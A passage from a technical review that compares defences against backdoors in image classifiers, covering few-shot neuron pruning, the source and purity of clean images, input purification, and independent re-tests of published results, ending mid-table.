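The weight masks account for most of the fall in attack success rate (ASR), and the image pattern mainly protects accuracy. The penalty has a small effect that differs between attacks and is hard to measure, because the paper gives two different results for the version without it. Against BadNets, that version's one-shot accuracy is 80.4% in one comparison and 66.3% in another. Since results for the same version can differ by 14 points, small differences between methods tested with ten images are weak evidence that one is better.

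Chai and Chen tested AWM against a simple attack by someone who knows about the defence. Because AWM reconstructs one trigger pattern at a time, they planted three triggers in the same network. With ten images, AWM lowered each trigger's attack success rate to between 10% and 16%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.8%. They left stronger adaptive attacks for future work.

The depth of the masked layer also made a large difference. When Chai and Chen used 100 images and masked only one layer of a small VGG network, the ASR was 3.3% after masking the first convolutional layer and 60.2% after masking the sixth. Wu and Wang found a similar result on handwritten digits, where deleting two neurons in the second convolutional layer lowered the ASR to 0.4%. These simple triggers may be easiest to remove in early layers, but Fine-Pruning deletes neurons only in the last convolutional layer.

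### Measuring each neuron's share of the backdoor

A neuron's importance can depend on which other neurons are present. Suppose that neurons A and B both detect the trigger, a white square. Deleting either one lowers the ASR from 100% to 90%, but deleting both lowers it to 0%. A defender who tested one neuron at a time might conclude that neither mattered much.

Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, avoid this mistake with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. In their method, ShapPruning, the team is the network's n neurons and the result is the ASR. The Shapley value of neuron i is

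$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\big[\text{ASR}(S_i(O)\cup\{i\})-\text{ASR}(S_i(O))\big]$$

where O runs over every order in which the neurons could be switched on, and Sᵢ(O) is the set of neurons already on when neuron i's turn comes. In the example with three neurons, there are six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 90 | 0 |
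| B, C, A | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A and B each get half of the 100 points and C gets none, so the defender knows to delete both A and B.

A real network has far too many orders to try, so ShapPruning samples about 50 of them. For each one, it starts with the complete network and removes neurons one by one. It saves time in two ways:

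- It stops once the ASR falls below a threshold such as 20%, and leaves the remaining neurons unscored for that order. Giving them a score of zero would underrate important neurons that happened to come late.
- After the first 30 orders, it tends to put the neurons with the highest scores so far near the front, so that it measures them more often.

In one test, 46 of the 50 neurons that this procedure ranked highest were among the top 70 in a much longer calculation with 5,000 orders, compared with 27 for an earlier sampling method.

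The defender can't calculate the ASR without a trigger, so ShapPruning first reconstructs one in much the same way as Neural Cleanse. It then prunes the highest-scoring neurons and fine-tunes the network on the clean images. With so few images, the reconstructed triggers were in roughly the right place but had the wrong shape and colour. This hardly affected the results on CIFAR-10, where using the real trigger instead changed accuracy and ASR by less than 0.1 points. It would be a more serious problem if the search picked the wrong target label, because ShapPruning would then prune neurons that support a class the attacker didn't target.

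The table shows results with one clean image per class. Each cell gives accuracy followed by ASR. The Neural Cleanse column gives results for retraining with the reconstructed trigger.

| Test | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | ShapPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 86.1% / 99.6% | 35.4% / 10.2% | 79.0% / 46.3% | 85.6% / 0.06% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 97.0% / 99.6% | 96.3% / 6.2% | 96.7% / 4.8% | 96.9% / 0.5% |
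| Traffic signs, warping | 98.2% / 98.1% | 37.9% / 10.8% | 97.9% / 97.1% | 97.5% / 0.9% |
| Faces, glasses | 98.4% / 100% | 90.7% / 0.05% | 98.5% / 64.3% | 95.9% / 0.6% |

ShapPruning deleted about 1% of the neurons, while Fine-Pruning deleted about 25%. The warping result is surprising, since a warp has no fixed pattern to reconstruct. Guan and colleagues explain that even triggers that vary from image to image rely on a few sensitive neurons. A reconstructed patch that activates those neurons may therefore be good enough, even if it looks nothing like the real trigger.

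The CIFAR-10 comparison with Fine-Pruning may be unreliable, because the paper also gives the same two numbers, 35.39% and 10.19%, as Fine-Pruning's results on CIFAR-100 without clean images. One of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

ShapPruning also has a version for defenders with no clean images. Many networks use batch normalisation, which stores the mean and variance of each channel's values during training. The method generates artificial images that match these statistics and uses them in place of real ones. Since the artificial images are imperfect, it also calculates each neuron's contribution to clean accuracy, and deletes neurons that matter to the backdoor but not to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.9% and accuracy from 86.5% to 83.0%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was also 0.9% after pruning, and accuracy fell from 62.1% to 59.5%.

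### Forgetting and clipping

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first train the network to misclassify the clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This mostly damages the neurons that ordinary images use, and the network then tends to give every clean image the target label.

The second step freezes the damaged weights θ̂ and learns one mask value per filter, so that the network classifies the clean images correctly again:

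$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathcal L(x;\ m\odot\hat\theta)$$

Filters that carry the backdoor push images towards the wrong label, which may be why their masks fall close to zero. The method then deletes those filters from the original, undamaged network. The second step has to work on whole filters because it might undo the first step if it could adjust every weight separately.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images (50 per class), deleting 41 neurons in some cases lowered the attack success rate of a BadNets patch from 100% to 0.2%. The pruning method did better than Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) against nine of 12 attacks. These results are strong for a small clean set, though 500 images is well above the few-shot range.

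*ACQ* (2023), short for activation clipping and quantizing, limits neurons' outputs without deleting any neurons. It is based on the observation that triggered images produce abnormally large or small values inside a backdoored network. One added component clips values outside a normal range, and another rounds values to a limited set of levels. This could help against backdoors that share neurons with ordinary images. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such a backdoor might depend on how strongly a neuron responds, not on which neurons respond. The ACQ paper reports that the method works with few clean images or none. With very few images, however, a defender might misjudge the normal range and clip useful signals too.

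### Pruning from the weights alone

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) looks for suspicious channels without using any images. A small trigger has to cause a large change inside the network, so a channel that detects it should be unusually sensitive to its input. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the image that caused it. This is hard to calculate exactly, but the channel's weights give an approximate upper limit.

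Within one layer, all channels receive the same inputs, so the method only has to compare σₖ, the largest factor by which channel k's own weights can stretch a signal. It deletes the channel if

$$\sigma_k>\text{mean}(\sigma)+u\times\text{sd}(\sigma)$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all channels in the layer. If the mean were 1.0, the standard deviation 0.2 and u equal to 3, the method would delete every channel above 1.6.

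Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, channel Lipschitz pruning lowered the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On TinyImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy fell by one percentage point. Pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. In the same experiments, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and neural attention distillation (NAD) used 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Their results are identical to the last digit for three of the seven attacks, so the comparison between them probably contains an error.

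The defender still has to choose u. Zheng and colleagues found that values between 3 and 4 worked on most CIFAR-10 networks, but they used 5 for TinyImageNet, and the best value for one VGG network was about 9. If u is too high, the method deletes nothing and the backdoor remains, while a value that is too low reduces accuracy, which a defender without clean images has no way to notice.

Hashemifar and colleagues used ten images to improve on this score. For each filter, they combined the weight-based measure with three others: how strongly the loss depends on the filter's weights (saliency), how active the filter is on clean images, and how closely its activity follows that of other filters in the layer:

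$$\text{score}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{saliency}}{\text{correlation}\times\text{activity}}}\times\sigma_k$$

A filter gets a high suspicion score if it activates weakly, behaves differently from its neighbours and has a large potential influence. With ten CIFAR-10 images, pruning the filters with unusually high scores lowered the average ASR of four attacks from 99.9% to 2.4%, and accuracy from 93.4% to 89.1%. The weight-based measure alone gave an ASR of 6.5% and an accuracy of 87.5%, so the ten images helped, but most of the reduction in ASR was possible without them.

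### Do the one-shot results hold up?

Hashemifar and colleagues also ran AWM and ANP with ten images, which gives a check on the original claims from another research group. Their results for AWM were much worse. The table compares published figures for BadNets-style patches on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Tested by | Clean images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
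| AWM | Chai and Chen | 10 | 87.8% | 76.5% | 9.0% |
| AWM | Hashemifar and colleagues | 10 | 93.4% | 74.6% | 65.0% |
| ANP | Chai and Chen | 10 | 87.8% | 60.4% | 32.8% |
| ANP | Hashemifar and colleagues | 10 | 93.4% | 80.1% | 2.3% |
| ShapPruning | Guan and colleagues | 10 | 86.1% | 85.6% | 0.06% |
| Filter ranking | Hashemifar and colleagues | 10 | 93.4% | 89.2% | 1.3% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | Zheng and colleagues | 0 | 93.9% | 93.5% | 1.4% |
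| Channel Lipschitz pruning | Hashemifar and colleagues | 0 | 93.4% | 86.6% | 7.2% |

AWM works better than ANP in one set of experiments and worse in the other, and the result also depends on the attack. In the tests by Hashemifar and colleagues, AWM lowered the ASR of a blended-pattern attack to 6.9%, while ANP left it at 100%. Averaged over four attacks, the ASR was 39% after AWM and 50% after ANP, both far worse than with channel Lipschitz pruning, which used no images.

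The papers disagree partly because they calculate ASR differently. Chai and Chen include images from the target class, so their 9.0% is about what a network without a backdoor would score. Wu and Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and Hashemifar and colleagues exclude those images. This difference can't explain the gap for AWM, though. Even if no target-class image in Chai and Chen's test counted as a successful attack, an ASR of 9.0% over all images would be at most 10% over the others, far below 65%.

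The backdoored networks also differ. Chai and Chen poisoned 5% of the training images, and Hashemifar and colleagues poisoned 1%. Guan and colleagues also poisoned 1%, but they used a VGG-type network, enlarged the images to 96 by 96 pixels and added a trigger of up to 10 by 10 pixels. The two groups that tested channel Lipschitz pruning both used a ResNet-18, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one test and 6.8 in the other. The method uses no images, so this difference must come from the backdoored networks or the settings, not the choice of clean images.

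The check by Hashemifar and colleagues has weaknesses of its own. They were promoting a competing method, and they chose its threshold from experiments that measured ASR, which a real defender cannot measure. The best threshold also varied with the attack. One of their statistical tests is hard to reconcile with their main results. Against the blended pattern, ASR was 91% after NAD and 1.4% after the new method, yet the new method showed no significant advantage in the test over ten runs.

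These results make it plausible that ten images can be enough to remove some simple backdoors from a CIFAR-10 classifier, but they don't show that a defender could rely on any of these methods against an unknown attack. ShapPruning has the best published one-shot figures, but they come from its inventors and depend on finding a usable trigger. A second group's results for AWM were unfavourable on two of the four attacks tested, and even in Chai and Chen's own experiments AWM reduced accuracy by about 13 points on average.

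## Experiments on the source and purity of the clean images

In most of the experiments so far, the defender's images came from the same collection as the training set, and the researchers knew they were clean. A real defender may have to use images from another source, generated images, or images picked out of a dataset that an attacker has poisoned.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Wei and colleagues kept the clean set at 5% of the training data and varied where the images came from. They compared five sources:

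- images the suspect model had trained on, without the poisoned ones
- images from the same collection that they had held out of training
- images with brightness changes that the training had not included
- synthetic images from an image generator
- for CIFAR-10 only, pictures from ImageNet, shrunk to the right size

The familiar images were an ideal case, because Wei and colleagues used their own record of which training images they had poisoned. They tested seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate against seven repair methods and ran each experiment five times.

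Familiar images preserved clean accuracy best with every method but sometimes left the backdoor in place, most clearly when the defender fine-tuned a model with a blended-pattern backdoor. Unfamiliar images cause more errors and so change the weights more, which can weaken the backdoor but also damage what the network has learned. But where familiar images had already removed a backdoor, unfamiliar ones sometimes raised the ASR.

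The table shows results for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. SAU retrains the network on adversarial examples.

| Repair method | Held-out | Changed brightness | Synthetic | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 89.0% / 1.3% | 86.9% / 0.3% | 88.4% / 0.5% | 82.7% / 0.0% |
| Neural polarizer | 87.9% / 0.2% | 87.6% / 0.4% | 87.3% / 1.0% | 84.3% / 0.1% |
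| Fine-tuning | 88.7% / 1.9% | 88.2% / 1.6% | 86.2% / 3.2% | 76.4% / 1.7% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% / 1.2% | 89.7% / 1.6% | 87.8% / 0.8% | 79.7% / 0.8% |
| SAU | 86.8% / 0.7% | 87.6% / 1.7% | 88.5% / 0.4% | 79.9% / 0.8% |

Clean images from all four sources removed this simple backdoor, but some preserved more accuracy than others. Using ImageNet pictures instead of held-out images lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with the neural polarizer and 12.3 points with fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that methods that change less of the network were less sensitive to the source.

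Synthetic images worked nearly as well as held-out ones on CIFAR-10, but very badly on TinyImageNet. After repair with FT-SAM and synthetic images, TinyImageNet models were only 15% to 22% accurate. In the neural polarizer tests by Zhu and colleagues, backdoored TinyImageNet models averaged 56.5% accuracy before any repair.

These experiments used 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, so they don't show how well a defender would do with ten images from an unfamiliar source.

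### Guided Input Calibration

Wei and colleagues also propose a way to make unfamiliar images more useful. Guided Input Calibration slightly changes each image before the repair so that the suspect model f classifies it correctly with more confidence. It looks for a transformation g that solves

$$\min_{g:\ \lVert g(x_i)-x_i\rVert_p\le\delta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

where x_i is a clean image, y_i its label, ℓ the loss and δ the largest change allowed. This is the reverse of searching for an adversarial example. In the experiments, g added a separate faint pattern to each image, adjusted over 100 steps, and changed no pixel by more than 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 on a scale of 255.

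| Test | Accuracy without calibration | Accuracy with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on ImageNet pictures | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FT-SAM on ImageNet pictures | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| Traffic signs, FT-SAM on synthetic images | 88–93% | 92–97% |
| TinyImageNet, FT-SAM on synthetic images | 15–22% | 40–45% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are for the patch, and the other rows cover three attacks. Calibration had little effect on ASR. For the CIFAR-10 patch, ASR rose by at most 1.0 point and fell by at most 1.5 points. A blended-pattern backdoor still had an ASR of about 10% after FT-SAM on ImageNet pictures, with or without calibration.

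The method adjusts images using a model that may have a backdoor. For a picture of a truck, an easy way to raise the model's confidence in the label "truck" could be to add something resembling the trigger. The clean set would then contain trigger-like patterns with correct labels, much like the data in a clean-label attack. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason and report that the adjusted images didn't look like poisoned ones.

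Their theorem doesn't rule out the problem. It covers a two-class model with features φ and final-layer weights W. If M is the greatest length a feature vector can have, and x′ is a training image that the model classifies with the same confidence p as g(x), then

$$\lVert\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\rVert^2\ \le\ 4M^2-\frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\Big(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^2$$

At p = 1/2 the limit is 4M², which holds for any two images. The limit tightens as confidence rises, so a confidently classified image must have features somewhat like those of x′. But x′ could be poisoned, since a backdoored model is also confident about its poisoned training images.

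### Poisoned images in the clean set

Defenders who take their clean images from an untrusted dataset may include poisoned ones by mistake. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much this harms five defences that need a clean set. Two of the defences remove backdoors, one detects poisoned images, one detects backdoored models, and one trains accurate models from data with wrong labels.

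| Defence | Clean set | Result with a pure set | Bad images | Result with bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 CIFAR-10 images | catches 99.95% of poisoned images | 1 | catches 3.1% |
| MNTD, a model detector | 1,000 digits | AUC of 99.9% | 10 | AUC of 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 1,000 traffic signs | ASR of 18.8% | 30 | ASR of 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 traffic signs | ASR of 12.6% | 8 | ASR of 81.8% |
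| MW-Net, for wrong labels | 100 CIFAR-10 images | accuracy of 91.2% | 20 | accuracy of 81.8% |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. The ASR before either repair was 97.4%, so eight poisoned images in 1,000 cancelled most of I-BAU's benefit. Both repair methods train the network to ignore a reconstructed trigger, while the poisoned images train it to respond to the trigger. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images because it puts the reconstructed trigger on fewer images.

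Suppose a defender draws n images at random from a training set with poisoning rate p. The formula used earlier for accidental triggers, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of drawing at least one poisoned image:

| Images drawn | 1% poisoning | 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 500 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

A draw of ten images is therefore much more likely to be pure. But if it does contain a poisoned image, that image makes up a tenth of the clean set. A draw of 500 at 1% poisoning would contain about five poisoned images, or 1% of the set, which is slightly more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU.

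Drawing one image per class doesn't avoid the problem, because a dirty-label attack gives every poisoned image the target label. If the attacker adds the trigger to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images from other classes and labels them "truck", a third of the 7,500 images with that label are poisoned. The defender's one "truck" image then has a one-in-three chance of being a triggered picture of something else. At 1% poisoning, the chance is 500 in 5,500, or about 9%.

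### Checking the images by eye

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could screen out poisoned images by eye, using 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. Three inspectors reviewed each set, looking at every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

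People who inspected CIFAR-10 images missed about 11% of the poisoned images in dirty-label backdoor attacks and more than 86% in attacks that left the labels correct. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. People might do better with ordinary photographs, because CIFAR-10 images are so small.

At those rates, an inspector who checked 1,000 images, 100 of them dirty-label poisons, would approve about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones. The approved set would still be 1.3% poisoned, enough to defeat I-BAU in the earlier test. With a clean-label attack, it would be about 9.5% poisoned, barely below the 10% before the inspection.

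Five automatic methods for finding outliers were also unreliable, and several did worse than random selection. One selected images close to a reconstructed "typical" image of each class. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, every image it selected from the target class was poisoned.

### Selecting clean images with Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a classifier trained only on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. It therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a classifier trained on one part has a high loss on the other. Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. A small network S with adjustable numbers ψ calculates the weight from the classifier's loss L_i on image i:

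$$\max_\psi\ \sum_i\big(1-S_\psi(L_i(\theta^*))\big)\,L_i(\theta^*)\qquad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_i S_\psi(L_i(\theta))\,L_i(\theta)$$

The classifier θ\* learns mainly from images with high weights, and S learns to give low weights to images that this classifier gets wrong. The procedure is:

1. Train the classifier for one pass through the whole dataset, giving every image the same weight.
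2. Take a batch of images and make a trial update to the classifier, using the current weights.
3. Adjust S so that the images with low weights are the ones on which the trial classifier has a high loss.
4. Undo the trial update and update the classifier again with the new weights. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every batch has had a turn.
5. Repeat the training with different random choices to get several pairs of classifier and weighting network.
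6. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image, and have each pair assign a weight to a different altered version. A clean image should keep a high weight despite these changes.
7. Average the weights and keep the highest-scoring images in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in about 500 seconds, none of them poisoned, against each of 12 poisoning attacks. The selected images also worked well in repairs. On traffic signs with a BadNets patch, the ASR after I-BAU was 10.7% with the selected images, 12.6% with images known to be clean and 96.6% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

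Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat Meta-Sift by adding noise to the poisoned images so that they would get high weights. Meta-Sift still selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them. Larger selections were less reliable. On traffic signs with the Narcissus attack, precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset.

Meta-Sift assumes that most images in each class are clean. It also needs a dataset large enough to train a classifier, which someone with a downloaded model and ten images doesn't have. It is more useful to someone who has the whole training set but doesn't know which images to trust.

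### Sorting with an outside model

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* describes another way to find clean images in a poisoned dataset. The method flags an image as suspicious if CLIP gives its label a low probability, which can reveal false labels. It also flags images that the victim's model learns unusually quickly, because a trigger makes the label easy to learn. Images that pass both checks form the clean set.

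The paper compared the selected images with a truly clean 5% sample in four existing defences. Against patches and blended patterns, the average ASR after Fine-Pruning was 18.2% with the selected images and 21.7% with the clean sample. After I-BAU, it was 25.7% with the selected images and 16.5% with the clean sample. The selected set contained about 70% of the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purity.

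The paper's own repair, which combines this sorting with further training, depends on CLIP having some ability at the task. In the test mentioned earlier, CLIP's accuracy of 7.5% was low but well above the 0.5% expected from guessing among TinyImageNet's 200 classes. On images of house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The repair removed a blended-pattern backdoor on that dataset but left the BppAttack backdoor with an ASR of 100%.

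In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use no outside model. They found that a backdoored model's predictions change less under small disturbances for poisoned images than for clean ones. Their method uses this difference to pick out a few likely clean images, then makes the model forget them while strengthening the backdoor. The resulting model misclassifies clean images but still gives poisoned ones the attacker's label, which separates the two groups. They report an average ASR of almost zero in models trained on the images identified as clean. Like Meta-Sift, the method requires the full training set.

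### Cleaning each picture before classification

A defender can avoid the need for a clean set by leaving the backdoor in the model and trying to destroy the trigger in every incoming picture. This also works for a customer who can't see the model's weights. A recent example is a method by Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*. It works in three stages:

1. A public image-tagging model lists what is in the picture, such as "church" and "tower", and also produces a more detailed numerical description.
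2. A simple transformation, such as blurring, disrupts any trigger.
3. An image generator restores the lost detail, guided by the blurred picture, the tags and the numerical description.

The suspect classifier then labels the restored image. The table compares SemPurify's results with those of five earlier methods, averaged over five attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy (the share of triggered images labelled correctly). Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

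| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% / 100% / 10% | 98% / 100% / 6% | 86% / 90% / 19% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 65% / 22% / 43% | 51% / 8% / 45% | 78% / 20% / 59% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 88% / 40% / 46% | 97% / 26% / 66% | 81% / 36% / 45% | 0.2 |
| ZIP | 76% / 3% / 72% | 81% / 7% / 75% | 81% / 7% / 79% | 1.0 |
| DataElixir | 89% / 1% / 69% | 95% / 14% / 34% | 86% / 34% / 56% | 15.3 |
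| SampDetox | 78% / 1% / 74% | 52% / 5% / 47% | 86% / 29% / 59% | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 86% / 1% / 85% | 91% / 2% / 86% | 84% / 3% / 83% | 0.5 |

SemPurify has the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, DataElixir stopped nearly every attack from producing the target label, but about 30% of triggered images still got a wrong label.

SemPurify also processes ordinary pictures, which makes the classifier less accurate on them. Clean accuracy on traffic signs fell by seven points on average, and by 16 points for the model with a warping backdoor. SemPurify also took half a second per picture on a powerful processor, which would be too slow for a car that has to react to signs as it drives.

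The five attacks were standard, and an attacker who knew about the defence could choose a trigger that is harder to remove. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, for example, the tagging model will probably list "sunglasses" and the generator will put them back. Yu and colleagues also assume that the tagging model is trustworthy.

Some methods in this group still need clean images. According to Yu and colleagues, *BDFirewall* (2025) uses a clean subset to set its detection thresholds. The paper reports that its method runs up to 294 times faster than SampDetox, though still about 30 times slower than ordinary classification. Even with SemPurify, a user would need some labelled images to measure how much the cleaning reduces accuracy on their own task.

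### Images the attacker may have influenced

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) also reduces the need for clean data by using distillation with unlabelled images. These can come from a different source than the training set, and the approach works if they don't activate the backdoor. The paper reports success against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with little loss of accuracy.

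An attacker can break that condition by choosing a trigger that already occurs in ordinary pictures, as in the distillation attack by Lee and colleagues described earlier. They also varied the source of the distillation images. The ASR in the new network was 100% with everyday photographs from COCO, another public collection, and 95% to 100% with computer-rendered images. It was at least 95% with a 50-class subset of ImageNet that included the target class, but zero when they left that class out. The zero is weak evidence of safety, because a network that never sees the target class in training is unlikely to output it anyway.

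Correctly labelled images don't necessarily solve this problem either. Lee and colleagues gave several repair methods 1% of ImageNet, or about 12,800 images. In one version of the attack, about 3% of ordinary pictures contain the pattern, so the clean set should have included several hundred such pictures with correct labels. On a ResNet-50, the ASR was still 99.8% after fine-tuning and 100% after Fine-Pruning. Fine-tuning lowered it to 3% on a ResNet-18, but clean accuracy fell from about 68% to 55%.

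The attacker may also have supplied the images. Ma (2025) showed in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* that poisoned images can give a new network a backdoor even if it learns from a clean model. The attacker adds a trigger to pictures and alters them so that the clean model assigns them the target label. The new network copies those answers and learns to associate the trigger with that label. A defender who uses pictures from the internet to train a replacement for a suspect model could therefore introduce a backdoor even if the suspect model had none.

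Generated images carry a similar risk. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an image generator that an attacker has altered to hide triggers in pictures of the target class. The pictures match the user's request and look normal, but a classifier trained on them acquires a backdoor. This attack and the similar one by Xiang and colleagues concern the training of new classifiers, but using the same pictures to repair a classifier could reinforce the link between trigger and target.

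A defender's position therefore depends on more than the number of clean images. Ten photographs that the defender took and labelled could be more useful than 500 from the attacker's dataset, though most papers would count the 500 as the easier setting. To judge whether a few-image result applies elsewhere, a reader also needs to know where the images came from, who checked the labels, and whether the attacker could have influenced the images or labels.

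## Re-tests of published defences

Most results for a removal method come from its inventors, who also chose the networks, attacks and settings. This may be why published results for NAD, I-BAU and AWM differ so much between papers. Other researchers have since tested many defences under the same conditions, and some have checked whether the usual metrics measure what they appear to measure.

### BackdoorBench

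BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, is a public test suite that runs attacks and defences with the same code. Its 2024 version contains 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main experiments pair 12 of the attacks with 16 of the defences across four datasets, four kinds of network and five poisoning rates, giving 11,492 results. All defences against a given attack start from the same backdoored model, which makes them easier to compare.

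The suite combines the changes in ASR and clean accuracy into one score, the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1\big]$$

Here Δ_ASR and Δ_CA are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy, written as fractions. Suppose a backdoored model has an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 93%. A defence that lowers these to 2% and 91% scores 0.98, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. A defence that ruins the network, lowering ASR to 0% and accuracy to 10%, scores 0.59, higher than the one that changes nothing. The formula treats any gain in accuracy as zero.

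Most defences scored well against a BadNets patch, but the blended pattern, another attack from 2017, was still hard to remove on all four datasets. Scores were much lower on TinyImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes.

A heavily poisoned model can be easier to repair than a lightly poisoned one. As the poisoning rate increased, the ASR remaining after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse first rose and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavily poisoned models fit the clean images less well, which gives fine-tuning more to correct. In the clean-label case mentioned earlier, the model classified 99% of the clean set correctly before repair at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at 10%. Testing only heavy poisoning may therefore make these defences look more effective than they are.

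Since the clean set for the fine-tuning defences stays at 5%, the benchmark doesn't show which of them would work best with ten images.

### A review of 183 defence papers

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% of the papers tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and the blended pattern, and few papers tested clean-label attacks. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and most didn't discuss how the defence affected a model without a backdoor.

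Abad and colleagues object to relying on clean training data more because of the images' source than their number. They ran each defence at its default settings, so their experiments don't show how the defences perform with fewer clean images.

Those experiments, more than 3,000 in all, tested 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They covered four network types, poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and models without a backdoor. The successful runs took over 170 days of computing time.

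The defences performed worse on harder datasets. On MNIST, NAD and PDB (a defence that works during training) lowered the ASR to between 10% and 18% and kept accuracy at 92% to 99%. The table shows CIFAR-100 results averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | Accuracy, model without a backdoor | Accuracy, 5% poisoning | ASR, 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
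| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |

BadExpert kept accuracy high but left most backdoors working. I-BAU reduced the accuracy of models that had no backdoor to about 40%, so using it as a precaution would have ruined a good classifier.

On ImageNet-1K, NAD and I-BAU reduced accuracy to almost nothing, and several other defences ran out of time or memory. Only Meta-Sift worked well, with an ASR below 1% and an accuracy of about 71%. It had failed badly on CIFAR-100, which suggests its default settings suit some datasets much better than others. Meta-Sift also needs the whole training set, so it doesn't help a defender with only a few images.

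The type of attack mattered most on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB lowered the ASR of simple triggers to 1% or less, with accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, the clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, was much harder to remove. Another training-time defence gave the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of 53%. Two defences lowered the ASR further but reduced accuracy to below 10%. Narcissus also evaded the detectors that Abad and colleagues tested, which did find successful BadNets attacks.

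Chance also had a large effect, so a single published run can be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be. This criticism of the ImageNet results is fair, because any defender with enough test images would notice that accuracy had collapsed and try gentler settings. It is less convincing where accuracy stayed high and the backdoor survived, because a defender without the trigger would see no reason to change the settings.

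### What a defence costs a model without a backdoor

A defence might lower a model's accuracy whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the accuracy loss a paper reports may not come from removing the backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measures this by applying each defence to a "twin" of the backdoored model, which has the same design, training schedule and random seed but no working backdoor. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins are trained with ten poisoned images among 50,000. Xu and colleagues use only twins with an ASR below 5%.

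The table gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for models with a BadNets patch and for their twins. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a 5% clean set and 11 random seeds. The averages for backdoored models include only successful removals, which for Neural Cleanse were eight of the 11.

| Defence | Loss, backdoored model | Loss, twin |
|---|---|---|
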